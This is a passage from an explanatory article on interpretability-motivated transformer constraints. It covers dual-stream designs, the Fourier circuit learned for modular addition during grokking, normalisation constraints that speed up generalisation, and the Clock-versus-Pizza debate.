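t_next = t + Attention(t + c, with values from t)

c_next = c + MLP(t + c)

The token stream starts as the token embeddings, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs add to it. This separation shows which kind of component produced a number, but not what the number means.

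A second restriction limits how heads share information. With six heads, a stream of 516 numbers divides into six channels of 86. If the heads are fully independent, each one takes its values from its own channel and writes back to the same channel. In a milder version, called Kronecker mixing, heads can exchange whole channels, each multiplied by a single number. Each projection then needs only 36 numbers, compared with 266,256 for an unrestricted matrix.

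Kerce and Fox trained models with about 29 million parameters on teaching materials for schoolchildren:

| Restriction | Validation loss | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.48 | 2.5 |
| Independent heads in attention | 2.50 | 3.3 |
| Independent channels in attention and MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9 |

The 8 per cent increase in loss raises perplexity by about 22 per cent. The unrestricted model in this table already has two streams, and in a separate experiment with a larger vocabulary, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. The milder restriction therefore probably raises the loss by more than 2.5 per cent compared with an ordinary transformer.

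In another variant, the token stream keeps the original embeddings unchanged, and attention writes to the context stream. A head can then copy only information about the original tokens, not the results of earlier layers. The loss was no worse than with two changing streams (2.66 against 2.67). An induction head would still work in this design, because it uses the earlier head's output only in its keys, which can be computed from both streams.

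The evidence that any of these models is easier to explain is weak. Kerce and Fox removed one stream at a time. The loss rose by 36 per cent without the token stream and by 9.5 per cent without the context stream, which they take as confirmation that the streams have separate functions. But the token stream contains the input embeddings, so removing it would do serious damage however attention used it.

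They also multiplied the attention scores by 16 after training, which makes each head put most of its weight on one token. The loss rose by 16 per cent with Kronecker mixing, which they interpret as a sign that the model had learned to select discrete tokens. But it rose by 20 per cent in the model without restrictions on its heads and by 27 per cent with independent heads in attention, so the restricted models are not the only ones that can tolerate sharper attention.

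The result for pronouns is more relevant. In the model with independent attention heads, one head attended most strongly to the word a pronoun refers to in 48.3 per cent of cases. In the unrestricted model, several heads did so in 25 to 30 per cent of cases. This suggests that independent heads specialise more, but Kerce and Fox did not trace any circuits and list that as future work.

### The Fourier circuit for modular addition

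If researchers already know which algorithm ordinary networks learn, they can choose a constraint that suits it. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. With the seven numbers 0 to 6, for example, 5 + 4 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all possible pairs. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on the other pairs until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. The researchers then studied the finished networks and found an algorithm that places the numbers on a circle:

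1. The embedding represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the full set of numbers winds round the circle.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the two inputs into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct.

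With seven numbers and the sum 5 + 4, the scores are:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the gap between the correct answer's score and the next-highest score from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, where k = 1 alone would give the neighbours of the correct answer a score of 0.998. The network the team studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

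To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the outputs. Removing any of the five raised the loss, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70 per cent. They also identified ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random (4.73).

The account also explained the delay. The team measured how much the network depended on the five frequencies at earlier points in training, and found that the circuit formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new pairs hardly changed. Performance then improved as training removed what the network had memorised. According to Barez and colleagues, the usual explanation is that a memorising circuit and a general one compete under weight decay, a penalty that favours small weights.

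### An architecture designed to fit the circuit

*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, March 2026) removed two freedoms that the Fourier algorithm doesn't seem to need. The algorithm stores numbers as angles, so Yildirim rescaled the residual vector to length 1 before and after every block and made the output layer use only the angles between vectors. Separately, because a + b equals b + a, Yildirim replaced learned attention with equal weights of one third on the three input tokens (a, b and the equals sign).

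The table shows the average number of epochs needed to generalise over ten runs. For multiplication, this means reaching 95 per cent accuracy.

| Network | Addition, low learning rate | Addition, high learning rate | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with layer normalisation | 54,160 | 7,800 | 28,220 |
| Length 1, with weight decay | 2,400 | 1,560 | 2,320 |
| Length 1, without weight decay | 2,480 | 820 | 2,200 |

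At the low learning rate, fixing the length made generalisation about 22 times faster, and accuracy on training and test pairs rose together. A higher learning rate also helps the ordinary network a great deal, so the advantage falls to a factor of five with weight decay and nine or ten without it. Multiplication benefits because, apart from zero, multiplying modulo 113 is equivalent to adding exponents modulo 112. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyse a trained transformer.

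With equal attention and ordinary layer normalisation, all ten networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on addition without the long delay.

Yildirim also checked what the faster networks had learned. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the outputs preserved more than 99 per cent accuracy. But the waves were much clearer in networks trained without weight decay, where the best-matching predicted wave explained 63 per cent of the variation in the MLP's activations, against at most 29 per cent with weight decay. Both versions generalised equally fast at the low learning rate, so speed and accuracy did not reveal this difference.

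Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, give more direct evidence about vector length. During training, they measured how much the loss of a network without normalisation would increase if its MLP received only the direction of its input. On the training examples, this increase was large while the network was memorising and smaller once it generalised. Normalising the MLP's input also gave the fastest generalisation of the main designs they tried.

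But normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys stopped the network from generalising within 10,000 epochs. Attention became too concentrated, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this interferes with an algorithm that needs information from both numbers. Yildirim's success with equal attention is consistent with that explanation.

### A task the constraint doesn't fit

Yildirim then tested networks on combining two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, where the result usually depends on which rearrangement is done first. Earlier analysis had found that networks solve this task with discrete groupings of rearrangements, not positions on a circle. Ordinary networks generalised in eight of ten runs, after about 40,000 epochs. Networks with vectors of length 1 learned the training examples perfectly but did not generalise in any of ten runs.

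Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only when it matches the structure of the task. The contrast supports this, although it comes from a single learning rate. Yildirim raised the rate for this task because no network, ordinary or restricted, had succeeded within 100,000 epochs at the rates used for addition. Yildirim does not claim that the task is impossible with vectors of length 1.

It is more puzzling that ordinary networks with equal attention reached about 99 per cent accuracy on the rearrangements. Only 7 in 120 pairs give the same result in either order, so a network that ignored order could be right on at most 53 per cent of all pairs. Yildirim's description of equal attention suggests that it forces a network to ignore order, but some information about order must have survived, perhaps because layer normalisation combined each token with its position before the head averaged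 them.

### One addition circuit or two?

Yildirim's reasoning also relies on a disputed distinction between two circuits for modular addition, which Zhong and others described in 2023. In the Clock, attention adds the angles, as in the algorithm above. In the Pizza, attention treats the two points on the circle as arrows from the centre and adds them. Their sum is long when they point in similar directions and short when they are nearly opposite. With seven numbers and k = 1, its length is 1.80 for numbers one apart and 0.45 for numbers three apart, so the signal depends on the difference between the inputs as well as on their sum.

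Yildirim treats the Pizza as a fragmented solution that relies on memorisation, and expects the constraints to favour the Clock. But Zhong's team had associated the Pizza with equal attention, the same design that removed the delay in Yildirim's networks.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both designs learn the same algorithm. They studied whole groups of neurons that share a frequency, including those in a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong's team published. In both networks, the inputs to the MLP's neurons formed the disc that comes from adding arrows. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks. Their conclusion is compatible with the waves that Nanda and colleagues found after the MLP, if attention only adds the arrows and the MLP does the remaining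 computation.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), however, reports that in networks trained with several learning rules, the score of the correct answer hardly depended on the difference between the inputs, which is how a Clock behaves. It also shows that the Clock's formula can explain 81 per cent of the variation in the outputs of an artificial Pizza. A good fit to Fourier waves, or high accuracy with five frequencies, therefore can't establish whether a network computes a Clock or a Pizza.

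### What these constraints assume

LISTA and CRATE were each designed from an update rule, which can be compared with the trained layers. Weight-sparse and dual-stream transformers have no such rule, so researchers have to find the algorithm as they would in an ordinary network, though with fewer or better-labelled connections. They face the same risks, as Drori's misleading circuits show. The Discrete Transformer is somewhere in between, because it limits the possible operations to a short list.

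In return, training can find a method that no designer expected. Yildirim's design gives up some of this advantage because it relies on an answer others had already found by post-hoc analysis, and it failed where that answer didn't apply.

Even requiring sparse weights favours some algorithms over others. The Fourier embedding needs a sine and a cosine for each number at each frequency, or 1,130 non-zero weights for 113 numbers and five frequencies. In a network with 2,048-dimensional vectors, a limit of one non-zero weight in 1,000 would leave only about 231 in the embedding, enough for one frequency. The network would have to be much wider, build the waves in a later layer or add in a different way.
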